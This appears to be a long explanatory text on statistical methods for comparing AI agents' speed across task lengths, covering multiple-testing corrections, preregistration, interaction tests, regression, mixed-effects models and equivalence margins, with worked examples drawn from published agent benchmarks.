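The rule needs a 5% threshold for each group, even though three independent tests will all pass only about one time in 8,000 if the agent has no advantage at any length. Relaxing the threshold to 0.37 would raise the chance of three false positives to 5% in that case. But if the agent were far faster on short and medium tasks and no faster on long ones, the first two groups would pass almost every time, and the evaluator would falsely claim an advantage at every length in about 37% of experiments. Berger showed that the rule's error rate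 is highest in cases like this, where one property just misses its standard and the others are all excellent. For one-tailed t-tests at the 5% threshold, the error rate in such cases approaches exactly 5%, so any looser threshold could push it above 5%.

Similarly, when a treatment in a drug trial has to work on each of two or more features of a disease, the FDA calls the measures of those features co-primary endpoints.

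### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose an evaluator wants to name the groups in which the agent is faster, and the one-tailed p-values are 0.012 for short tasks, 0.030 for medium tasks and 0.041 for long tasks.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related.

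With three groups, an evaluator using Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3. If it is below that threshold, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/2, and the largest below 0.05. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. The threshold can rise after the first test because, if the agent really is faster in the group with the smallest p-value, a false positive is possible only in the other two. Holm's procedure always finds at least as many significant groups as Bonferroni, with the same protection against false positives.

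Benjamini-Hochberg instead targets the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at or below k × 0.05/m, where k is its rank. That p-value and every smaller one count as significant.

| Group | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
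| Short | 0.012 | below 0.0167, passes | below 0.0167, passes | below 0.0167, passes |
| Medium | 0.030 | above 0.0167, fails | above 0.025, fails | below 0.033, passes |
| Long | 0.041 | above 0.0167, fails | not tested | below 0.05, passes |

With Holm's procedure, the evaluator can name only the short group as one where the agent is faster. Yet all three p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator can also claim that the agent is faster in all three groups. These results seem contradictory, since an agent that is faster in every group must be faster on medium tasks.

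One lucky group can produce a false claim under Holm's procedure but not under the all-groups rule. After the short group has passed, the agent might still have no advantage on either medium or long tasks. An evaluator willing to claim an advantage on either would then have two chances to be wrong, so the threshold is 0.025 instead of 0.05. Under the all-groups rule, both groups would have to pass by luck in the same experiment to produce a false claim. However, the all-groups rule doesn't allow claims about only some of the groups. If the p-value for long tasks had been 0.06, it would have supported no claim, while Holm's procedure would still have supported the claim about short tasks.

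Holm's procedure limits the chance of wrongly naming any group to at most 5%. The all-groups rule puts the same limit on the chance of wrongly claiming an advantage at every length. Benjamini-Hochberg allows somewhat more errors, because it only keeps the average share of named groups that are wrong at or below 5%. For example, if an agent is much faster on short tasks and no faster on the rest, an evaluator using Benjamini-Hochberg will wrongly name a second group in about 6.6% of experiments.

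The Benjamini-Hochberg correction allows some false positives. With three groups, that is a small concession, but it gains little. The correction makes more sense with dozens of exploratory tests, where a few false leads are tolerable. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) studied how AI agents behaved as problems piled up in 120 simulated runs of healthcare tasks. They compared more than a dozen features of the agents' responses across three stages and reported Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted results.

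An evaluator with independent groups doesn't have to choose between the all-groups claim and partial ones. Hochberg's procedure, one of the methods in the FDA guidance, uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 0.05, the agent counts as faster on every group. If not, the next largest has to be below 0.025 for the agent to count as faster on the remaining groups, and so on. In the example, the evaluator could name all three groups with at most a 5% chance of naming any wrongly. Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are correlated, but Hochberg's requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. Length groups with separate tasks should usually meet that requirement.

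### The argument over naming groups

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, disputes that naming particular groups calls for a correction. The paper's example is a study of gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, with p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. A researcher who concludes that there is a difference for biology relies on one test, which has a 5% false-positive rate however many other tests the researcher runs. Rubin considers the 14% chance of at least one false positive across the three tests irrelevant to that conclusion. In Rubin's view, the researcher needs to correct only when claiming that attitudes differ in "at least one science".

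Rubin adds that an unnecessary correction reduces power. The loss is substantial in small groups. With 15 tasks in each group and a true standardised effect of 0.5, a Bonferroni correction for three groups lowers the chance of detecting the time saving from 58% to about 36%.

Benjamini, who co-developed the false discovery rate, worries in *Selective Inference* (2020) that researchers pick out the significant results after testing, and that readers mainly see those. One study examined more than 100 types of food for links with prostate cancer, and its abstract reported the three that were significant at 0.05: tomatoes, tomato sauce and pizza. The study drew wide press coverage and nearly 2,000 citations. Of six later meta-analyses, four were inconclusive. Another study assessed eight associations between influenza vaccination in pregnancy and autism. Its abstract singled out vaccination in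 the first trimester, although the p-value for that association was well above 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction.

Both studies reported their other tests, but Benjamini argues that selecting which results to highlight does as much damage when the rest are reported as when they are hidden. Replacing p-values with confidence intervals doesn't help either, because a researcher who highlights the intervals that exclude zero is making the same selection.

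Both arguments are correct about the error rate they describe, but they disagree about which one a reader should care about. Rubin's position is convincing for a company that has three products, one for each length of task, and will decide separately whether to put the new agent into each. A paper introducing a new agent is usually in a different situation. If it reports that the agent is "significantly faster on long tasks" because long tasks happened to be the significant group, it would have reported the same about short tasks if they had been significant instead. The claim is in effect that the agent is faster on at least one group, so it needs a correction. Publishing the uncorrected p-values for all groups as well lets a reader who cares about only one group use that test alone.

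### The price of requiring every group

The all-groups rule needs no correction, but it makes real advantages harder to demonstrate. If three independent tests each have 80% power, all three pass only 51% of the time (0.8³). For an 80% chance that all three pass, each test needs about 93% power (the cube root of 0.8).

This requires about 48% more tasks per group. For a standardised effect of 0.5, each group needs about 40 tasks instead of 27, so three groups need 120 instead of 81. With only 15 tasks per group, an evaluator has an 80% chance of passing all three tests only if the saving in every group is about 0.84 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

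The chance that all the tests pass depends most on the group with the lowest power. If the tests on short and medium tasks have 95% power but the test on long tasks has only 40%, all three pass 36% of the time. Since failures and timeouts tend to remove long tasks, the evaluator should usually spend any extra budget on those.

### Tests that nobody counted

A correction works only if m includes every test that could have led to the same claim. Suppose an evaluator compares two agents using two underlying models, three metrics and three groups of tasks. That makes 18 tests, and if they are independent and the agents are equally good, the chance of at least one false positive is 60%. If the write-up covers only completion time with the better-looking model, readers see three tests, and a Bonferroni correction for three seems adequate even though the evaluator should have divided the significance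 threshold by 18.

Other uncounted tests leave even less trace. An evaluator may try a second benchmark and drop it, move a group boundary, switch from seconds to ratios, or choose the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which agent won. Each choice may look reasonable, and the evaluator may not think of it as a test.

The all-groups rule's 5% limit on false claims assumes that the evaluator fixed the groups and the metric beforehand. Someone who tries time, steps and cost, and reports whichever metric is significant in all three groups, has up to three chances of a false all-groups claim. Dropping a failed group also raises the risk. If the agent always passes in two of four groups but has no advantage in the other two, an evaluator who allows one failure and then claims success in "all" the remaining groups will make a false claim nearly 10% of the time.

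Researchers don't correct for every test they run in their careers, so they need a rule for which tests to count. A workable rule is to count every test that would have led to the same announcement if it had succeeded. All 18 tests above count if any one of them could have led to the headline "our agent is faster", but a separate test of whether the agent uses less memory doesn't count.

### What preregistration fixes

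Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date others can check, before collecting the data. For a timing comparison, the plan would state the tasks, group boundaries, metric, underlying models, test, tail, rule for failed runs and intended claim. Readers can then count the tests and see whether the evaluator changed any of these choices. The FDA guidance asks drug companies to specify all measures, time points, patient groups, doses and analyses before choosing a suitable correction. Adding analyses later can bring back the multiple-testing problem unless the company adds them before analysing the data and adjusts the correction.

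Preregistering tests does not correct for how many there are. Twelve preregistered tests have the same 46% familywise error rate as twelve unplanned ones. Benjamini similarly complains that transparency reforms mostly target selection that readers cannot see. An evaluator can follow a preregistered plan exactly and still put only the best of the twelve results in the abstract.

A preregistered plan does not guarantee a sound measurement. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a preregistered series of experiments on a software layer meant to keep AI agents calm when users provoke them. In a practice run, a fault in the test software kept the layer from being told whether a message was hostile. The part that responds to provocation therefore never switched on, but the results still met the target. The practice run had measured the effect of the layer's other features, such as a calmer default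 instruction. Sharma found the fault before the main experiment.

The main experiment is an example of an all-groups rule, though it measured calmness rather than speed. Four AI models each wrote replies with and without the layer, and the same four models scored all the replies for reactivity on a scale from 1 to 5. This gave 16 combinations of writer and judge, or cells, each with a paired t-test on 17 prompts. The preregistered rule required the layer to win in every cell.

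The layer's replies were less reactive in 15 of the 16 cells. In the remaining cell, where Gemini 3.5 Flash judged replies by GPT-5.5, they were very slightly more reactive, by 0.04 points. Sharma reported that the experiment had missed its target, which required the layer to win in every cell. An earlier version with three models and nine cells had failed in the same cell. Adding a fourth model could not have turned that failure into a success, because extra cells can only make it harder to win in all of them. If the target had been to win in at least one cell, every added model would have been another chance of success.

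Sharma left the main p-values uncorrected, arguing that the every-cell rule was stricter than any single test. That would be a good reason if the rule had required a significant result in each cell. But three cells fell short of significance and Sharma counted only one as a failure, so the rule required only a difference in the right direction. If the layer had no effect in one cell and a strong effect in the other 15, it would pass this rule about half the time. Success in all 16 cells would therefore have been weak evidence that the layer worked in each one.

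The p-values support a narrower claim about particular cells. Thirteen were below 0.05, and Sharma reports that 11 of those also passed a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests, with a threshold of 0.0031. The other two were 0.009 and 0.045. Holm's procedure would add the cell at 0.009, because its threshold at that step is 0.05/5, or 0.01. The cells are related because four judges scored the same replies, but neither correction requires independence.

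### The 98 tests in SWE-Skills-Bench

Han and colleagues have a benchmark that measures whether instruction documents called skills help coding agents. They tested each of 98 skills at the 0.05 level, using its average results across four combinations of agent and model. They also tested each skill separately in every combination, which added 392 tests. They did not correct for the number of tests in either set.

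Six of the 98 overall tests were significant. If no skill had any effect and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 4.9 tests would be significant, and over a third of such studies would find six or more. The count alone is therefore little evidence that any skill matters.

Only six of the 392 separate tests were significant, although a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 20 by chance. This is probably because 69% of the paired runs had identical outcomes with and without the skill, and a difference of zero adds no information to a sign-flip test. If a skill changes the outcome on only five of its ten tasks, the two-tailed p-value cannot go below 0.0625. Many of these tests therefore could not produce a false positive. The same effect may have lowered the false-positive rate in the overall tests, though probably by less, because an average over four combinations is less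 often exactly zero.

Han and colleagues also ran the t-test and the Wilcoxon test on the overall results, and both picked out the same six skills, so the findings don't depend on the choice of test. They could still be due to luck, because all three tests used the same runs.

None of the six skills would have remained significant after a correction. The Bonferroni threshold for 98 tests is 0.00051, but the smallest two-tailed p-value a sign-flip test can give with ten tasks is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Even a skill that improved all ten tasks would have failed. With 12 tasks per skill, passing would have been possible. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict, but it would have required at least four skills with the smallest possible p-value. A skill can reach that value only if all ten differences point the same way, and the published counts rule this out for three of the six, so at most three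 could have reached it.

The lack of a correction doesn't weaken the study's main conclusion, that most skills have no detectable effect, because a correction would only have moved six more skills into that category. The effects of the named skills are less certain, although other evidence supports some of them. The most helpful skill teaches agents to use a particular software library for configuration. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without it, which plausibly explains the improvement.

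To confirm the six, an evaluator could treat the 98 tests as a screening round and retest only those six skills on new tasks. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and ten tasks can be enough to reach it if a skill helps consistently. The same approach works when an agent looks faster in one length group out of many. The evaluator would run only one test on new tasks of that length, so no correction is needed.

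## Testing whether the time saving changes with task length

A retest on new long tasks can confirm that an agent is faster on long tasks, but it can't show that the agent saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. That would require comparing two savings, and the retest measures only one. For the same reason, it can't show that the saving is the same for short and long tasks, or that it shrinks as tasks get longer.

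Suppose an evaluator tests three groups of tasks, sorted by length, using log ratios, where a negative value means the new agent was faster. The p-values use the normal distribution to keep the arithmetic short.

| Group | Mean log ratio | Standard error | Time ratio (95% interval) | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.90) | 0.001 |
| Medium | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.02 |
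| Long | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 (0.64 to 1.41) | 0.40 |

The agent is faster on short and medium tasks, but the table doesn't show that it loses this advantage on long ones. The estimate for long tasks is much less precise, and its interval easily includes the 26% saving on short tasks.

### Comparing the groups directly

To compare long tasks with short ones, the evaluator subtracts one mean from the other. The groups contain different tasks, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

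difference = −0.05 − (−0.30) = 0.25

standard error = √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22

The difference is 1.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.26. When the difference is converted back from logarithms, the time ratio is 28% higher on long tasks than on short tasks, with a 95% interval from 17% lower to about twice as high. The advantage may disappear on long tasks, stay the same or grow.

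P-values as far apart as 0.001 and 0.40 can arise even when the true effects are equal. Gelman and Stern (2006) therefore stress, in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, that the problem is not only that significance thresholds are arbitrary.

The mistake is common in published research. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers compared two effects and could have made the mistake. They used the correct test in 78 of these articles, and in the other 79 they relied on one effect being significant and the other not. In a further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, the reviewers found no correct comparisons and at least 25 wrong ones. In about a third of the error cases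 in the main review, the reviewers were convinced that the missing test would have been significant. In the rest, the non-significant effect was smaller but in the same direction, and the article didn't give enough information to tell whether the effects differed.

AI evaluators can invite the same misreading. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, moved its tests from the software platform Vivaria to another, Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a paired t-test for each of five AI models, comparing its scores on the two platforms. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the platform, which is a fair reading of the tests. To show that they were more sensitive than the other three, METR would have had to compare the size of the score difference across models.

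Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap doesn't replace the test either. An article in *The Psychologist* explains that this check is too strict for independent effects, because the combined width of the two intervals is usually about 40% larger than the width of the interval for their difference. Two groups can therefore differ significantly even if their intervals overlap.

Charts of timing results often make the comparison impossible. If a chart shows each agent's mean time with its own error bar, the bars mostly reflect variation between tasks, which pairing was meant to remove. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that readers can judge such a comparison only if the chart shows the differences between the agents' times, with error bars for those differences.

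With three or more groups, a heterogeneity test checks whether all the savings could be equal. The evaluator first averages the groups, weighting each by one divided by its squared standard error. The weights here are 100, 100 and 25, and the average is −0.228, a saving of about 20%. The test statistic adds up each group's squared distance from this average, multiplied by its weight:

Q = 100 × 0.072² + 100 × 0.028² + 25 × 0.178² = 1.39

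If the true savings were equal, Q would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. With 2 degrees of freedom, a value of 1.39 gives a p-value of 0.50. (In small groups this approximation gives somewhat too many false positives, and Welch's analysis of variance is a better choice.)

A p-value of 0.50 doesn't show that the savings are equal, because a test for a difference between groups has much less power than a test of the overall saving. Suppose an evaluator has two equally large groups and enough tasks for 80% power to detect an average saving of 20 seconds. If the true saving is 30 seconds in one group and 10 in the other, the difference is also 20 seconds, but its standard error is twice that of the average, so the test has only 29% power. The evaluator would need four times as many tasks to reach 80%, or sixteen times as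 many if the difference were 10 seconds.

### The answer depends on the scale

An agent that takes 20% less time on every task saves 4 seconds on a 20-second task and 60 seconds on a 300-second task. With enough tasks, a test on the savings in seconds would correctly find a strong effect of task length, while a test on log ratios would correctly find none because the percentage saved is constant.

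The two scales can show opposite trends. If the agent saves 10 seconds on the 20-second task and 30 seconds on the 300-second task, the saving grows with task length when measured in seconds but falls from 50% to 10% as a percentage. A claim that the advantage "grows with task length" is therefore incomplete without a unit. If an agent is faster on every short task and slower on every long one, however, that reversal appears in both seconds and ratios.

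*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on accuracy that had this problem. Qwen3-8B, an open AI model, worked through chains of small calculations, in which each step needed the previous result, and lists of separate calculations. Zhao tested whether doubling the length from 24 to 48 steps lowered accuracy more on the chains than on the lists, measuring accuracy as the share of runs in which the first 24 steps were all correct.

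That share fell by 9.5 percentage points for the chains and 3.6 points for the separate calculations. The difference was 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 11.3, so the drop seemed larger for the chains. Zhao also compared the two on the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of success and is standard for proportions. On that scale the difference was −2.35, with an interval from −4.04 to −0.95, so the drop seemed larger for the separate calculations instead.

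The reversal happened because the model almost never failed on the short lists of separate calculations. Its success rate on them fell from 99.9% to about 96%, which is a small drop in percentage points but multiplied the failure rate by more than thirty. Zhao's plan had not covered results with opposite signs, and Zhao reported the comparison as inconclusive. An evaluator can avoid choosing between two contradictory results afterwards by naming one scale as the main one, with a reason, before the experiment.

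### Fitting one line through all the tasks

The heterogeneity test ignores the order of the groups. It would give the same result if the medium tasks had the smallest saving. Regression uses the order and also makes the group boundaries unnecessary. The evaluator fits a single line to all the tasks:

log ratio = a + b × log₂(length / 8 minutes) + error

Task length is the time a human takes to do the task. The intercept, a, is the average log ratio for an 8-minute task, with 8 minutes chosen as an arbitrary reference point. The slope, b, is the change in the log ratio each time the length doubles. If the slope is zero, the percentage saving is the same at every length, and if it is positive, the percentage saving shrinks as tasks get longer.

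Here are log ratios for twelve invented tasks, two at each length:

| Human time (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| Another task | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.25 |

Least squares gives an intercept of −0.154 and a slope of 0.038, so the estimated time ratio is 0.86 for an 8-minute task and rises by about 4% with each doubling of task length. The slope has a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.090 (two-tailed p = 0.14). The time saving may shrink as tasks get longer, but the slope is too uncertain to establish that.

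The line also gives a predicted ratio at any length:

| Human time | Predicted time ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| 8 minutes | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| 32 minutes | 0.92 | 0.79 to 1.08 |
| 128 minutes | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.28 |

The intervals are narrowest near the middle of the data and widen towards the ends. They apply to the average over many tasks of a given length. The range for a single new 32-minute task is much wider, from 0.65 to 1.31. No task took longer than 32 minutes, so the last row is an extrapolation, and its interval is trustworthy only if the line stays straight beyond 32 minutes.

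Analysing only the four longest tasks would give a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.24 for their average time ratio. At the same average length, the line gives an interval from 0.79 to 1.04. This interval is narrower because all twelve tasks help to estimate both the trend and the scatter around it. This requires assuming that the trend is straight and that the scatter is about the same at every length. A plot of the log ratios against length will show large departures from these assumptions, such as an agent that does best on medium tasks.

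For detecting a steady trend, regression is only slightly better than well-chosen groups. If the log lengths are evenly spread, comparing the longest third of the tasks with the shortest third requires about 12% more tasks than regression for the same precision. Splitting the tasks at the median requires a third more. Regression's main advantages are that it predicts the time saving at each length and doesn't need group boundaries, which can be disputed.

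As with length groups, the task lengths must come from a source other than the runs being compared. Otherwise, luck in the baseline's runs will create a false trend.

Random errors in the human times flatten the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within about a factor of 4. If each of the twelve human times above came from timing one person, errors of that size would shrink the slope by roughly 40%, so the true slope would be nearer 0.06. These errors don't create a trend where none exists, so a significant slope is still evidence that the saving changes with task length. But a flat line is weaker evidence of a constant saving than it would be if the human times were exact.

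Even an accurate slope doesn't show what would happen if someone made a task longer, because long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways. They may use different software or need more reading. Zhao's experiments avoided this problem by giving the same model the same problem at two lengths. In the pilot, the first 24 steps were all correct in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment on that model, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect, and the request for more steps accounted for little. For a timing comparison, an evaluator could ask both agents to copy 5, 20 and 80 rows of the same table. The software would stay the same, so the change in the time ratio would come from the number of rows.

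### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements treat task length as continuous, though they predict success and not speed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that took people between a second and 30 hours. For each agent, they fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

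p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon". β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly resampled families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR doesn't publish the agents' exact times because they vary greatly with the model's provider and the agent's setup.

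The long end of the curve depended on few tasks. The version METR released in January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

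Horizon estimates can depend heavily on a few tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total. It fell mainly because the model had done very well on a few long machine-learning tasks in the public set.

Results on short tasks also affected the estimated horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's record. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. A straight line fitted to log ratios has the same weakness, because a few odd results on very short tasks can tilt it and change the predicted saving on long ones.

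Estimates of an agent's horizon also depend on the curve fitted to the data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simpler curve fits the 2025 data about as well. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this curve puts the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time at 0.32 of its 50% horizon, compared with 0.25 in METR's estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR tried about ten reasonable curves, and the estimates of the 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5.

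*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest update. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluator who wants to know how a speed advantage changes with task length also has to add long tasks, because a curve fitted to shorter ones can't replace them.

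### Repeated runs and partial pooling

If each agent runs several times on every task, the evaluator can average the log times for each agent and task, subtract to get one log ratio per task, and fit the line as before. A mixed-effects model does the whole analysis in one step. For a run on task i, it sets

log time = tᵢ + g × (a + b × xᵢ + uᵢ) + run error

where g is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the new agent, and xᵢ is the task's log length. The term tᵢ is the baseline's typical log time on that task. The intercept and slope, a and b, mean the same as before. The new term, uᵢ, lets the agent's advantage on each task differ from the line. Statisticians call a and b fixed effects because they are the same for all tasks, and uᵢ a random effect because the model treats its values as random draws from a common distribution.

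If both agents have the same number of runs on every task, this model gives the same intercept and slope as regression on the averages. It is useful when run counts differ, for instance after infrastructure failures, because it gives less weight to tasks with few runs. It doesn't correct the bias that arises when the slow runs are the ones that fail. Leaving out uᵢ would repeat the earlier mistake of treating every run as a separate task.

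The US standards institute NIST describes this family of statistical models as a promising way to analyse AI benchmarks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied the version for right and wrong answers to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This version often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for performance on similar new questions. NIST notes that this precision requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the method can help check.

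The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers, as Wang did for coding tests. The language models that NIST examined averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their answers to each table question were more consistent between runs, but their performance varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore do more to make the table results precise, while repeating runs would help relatively more with the fallacy results.

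Mixed-effects models also allow partial pooling. An evaluator can estimate the saving in each length group separately, which is noisy, or use one average for all groups, which ignores any real differences. Partial pooling gives a compromise that depends on how precise each group's estimate is. The weight on a group's own result is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true savings across groups and SE is that group's standard error. The rest of the weight goes to the overall average.

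If earlier comparisons suggest that τ is about 0.10 on the log scale, then in the opening example the short and medium groups' own results each get a weight of 0.5, and the long group's result gets a weight of 0.2.

| Group | Saving, estimated separately | Saving, partially pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 26% | 23% |
| Medium | 18% | 19% |
| Long | 5% | 17% |

The long group's estimate moves most because it was the least precise. This makes the evaluator less likely to report a large failure on long tasks that was mostly noise, but it would also make a real failure look smaller than it was.

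Three groups are too few to estimate τ well. In this example, the groups differ less than chance alone would usually produce, so a common method estimates τ as zero and gives all three the same 20% saving, although the true savings may still differ. Taking τ from earlier comparisons, or reporting results for several plausible values, is better. With dozens of tasks or models, the amount of pooling can be estimated from the data. METR tested different amounts by predicting success on families of tasks left out of the fit. Predictions improved as it pulled the models' slopes closer to a common value, and were best when every model had the same slope.

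### Showing that the saving is the same at every length

A developer may want to claim that the time saving is the same at every task length, for example to quote one percentage for all tasks. A non-significant slope or heterogeneity test can't support this claim, because a very small experiment will almost always give a non-significant result. To support it, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and show that the true difference lies within it.

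The margin should depend on the decision being made. Suppose the developer would quote one figure as long as the time ratios on short and long tasks differ by a factor of no more than 1.25. On the log scale, the margin is ±0.22. To claim equivalence at the 5% level, the evaluator needs the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the evaluator runs two one-tailed tests, one against each end of the margin. In the opening example, the difference is 0.25 and its 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.62, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence.

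An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing this interval could set it at ±0.65 and declare the savings "equivalent". That margin would allow the time ratio on long tasks to be almost twice the ratio on short ones. Any result passes if the margin is wide enough, so the evaluator has to choose both the margin and the scale before the first run.

With regression, it is safer to set the margin for the whole range of lengths than for one doubling. In the twelve-task example, the time ratio rises by only 4% per doubling of task length, but by about 21% over the five doublings from 1 to 32 minutes.

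Showing that the time saving is equivalent for short and long tasks usually takes many more tasks than showing that one agent is faster. In the opening example, the standard error of the difference between short and long tasks is 0.22. If the true savings are identical, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.076 to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a factor of 1.25. That would require nearly nine times as many tasks in each group. A margin of 1.10 would require about 47 times as many.

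## Checking two published comparisons

Published comparisons rarely include every number needed to judge a claim about speed, but a reader can often work out some of the missing ones. For example, Jiang and colleagues tested the smartphone agent AppAgentX on tasks in three length groups, and their paper gives a t-value for each group but not the number of tasks. A 2026 comparison of two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, gives the number of tasks and failures but includes only one timed run per agent on each task.

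### How AppAgentX saves time

Many phone agents ask a language model what to do at every step, even in a routine they have completed many times. AppAgentX records its past tasks, including the pages it visited, the buttons and fields on them, and the actions that led from page to page. It searches this record for recurring sequences of actions and saves each one as a shortcut.

On a later task, the agent takes a screenshot and compares the buttons and fields it detects with the stored ones. If a match belongs to a shortcut, the language model checks whether the shortcut's description suits the task. If it does, the model fills in details such as the text to type, and the agent performs the whole sequence without reasoning about each tap. If the match fails, the agent goes back to choosing one action at a time.

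*Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, calls this approach action abstraction. It points out that added work, such as parsing the screen or retrieving stored information, can cancel out an apparent saving. AppAgentX's matching step is added work of this kind, because the agent does it even on pages where no shortcut applies.

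Jiang and colleagues tested the shortcuts on the AppAgent benchmark, which has 50 tasks in nine phone apps, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. Adding shortcuts to an agent that already had the memory cut the average number of steps from 9.1 to 5.7 and the average time per step from 23 to 16 seconds. The success rate hardly changed, going from 70.8% to 71.4%. The memory raised the success rate much more, since GPT-4o without any memory solved only 16.9% of the tasks.

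### The tests in three length groups

Jiang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of steps in an expert's demonstration of each one, so neither agent's runs could affect the grouping. Tasks with up to 5 steps were short, those with 6 to 10 were medium and those with more than 10 were long. The researchers repeated each task five times by default and averaged the results. They compared times only on the tasks that every method solved.

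They then ran a one-tailed paired t-test in each group and concluded that the results confirmed the agent's "stability under varying task difficulties". An early version of the paper reported only that every p-value was below 0.05, next to a chart of the two agents' times. A longer version added the mean differences, the t-values and upper bounds on the p-values. From these, a reader can recover the last three columns of this table:

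| Group | Mean difference | t | p | Standard error | Fewest observations | 95% interval for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −12.4 s | −3.45 | < 0.01 | 3.6 s | 6 | 3 to 22 s |
| Medium | −30.7 s | −5.12 | < 0.001 | 6.0 s | 8 | 17 to 45 s |
| Long | −75.3 s | −6.89 | < 0.001 | 10.9 s | 6 | 47 to 103 s |

The standard error is the mean difference divided by t, so for short tasks it is 12.4/3.45, or 3.6 seconds. The bound on the p-value gives the minimum number of observations. For a one-tailed p-value below 0.01, t has to be below −3.75 with five observations and below −3.36 with six, so with a t of −3.45 there must have been at least six.

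The reported results probably also put an upper limit on the size of the short group. Jiang and colleagues wrote the p-values for the other two groups as "< 0.001". If they wrote every p-value below 0.001 this way, the short group had at most about 25 observations, because a t of −3.45 in a larger group gives a p-value below 0.001.

The intervals in the table are for the smallest possible groups. Larger groups would narrow them only a little, because the standard error is known and only its multiplier would change. With 25 short observations instead of 6, the interval would run from 5 to 20 seconds. So the size of the savings is uncertain whatever the number of observations, and on long tasks the agent might save 50 seconds or 100.

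### Tasks or runs

All of this assumes that the observations are independent. Jiang and colleagues don't state whether an observation is a task or a single run, but they report averages over the repeats, which suggests that it is a task. Each group can't have had just five observations, one for each repeat of the whole set, because the short group's t-value would then give a p-value of 0.013, and the reported value is below 0.01.

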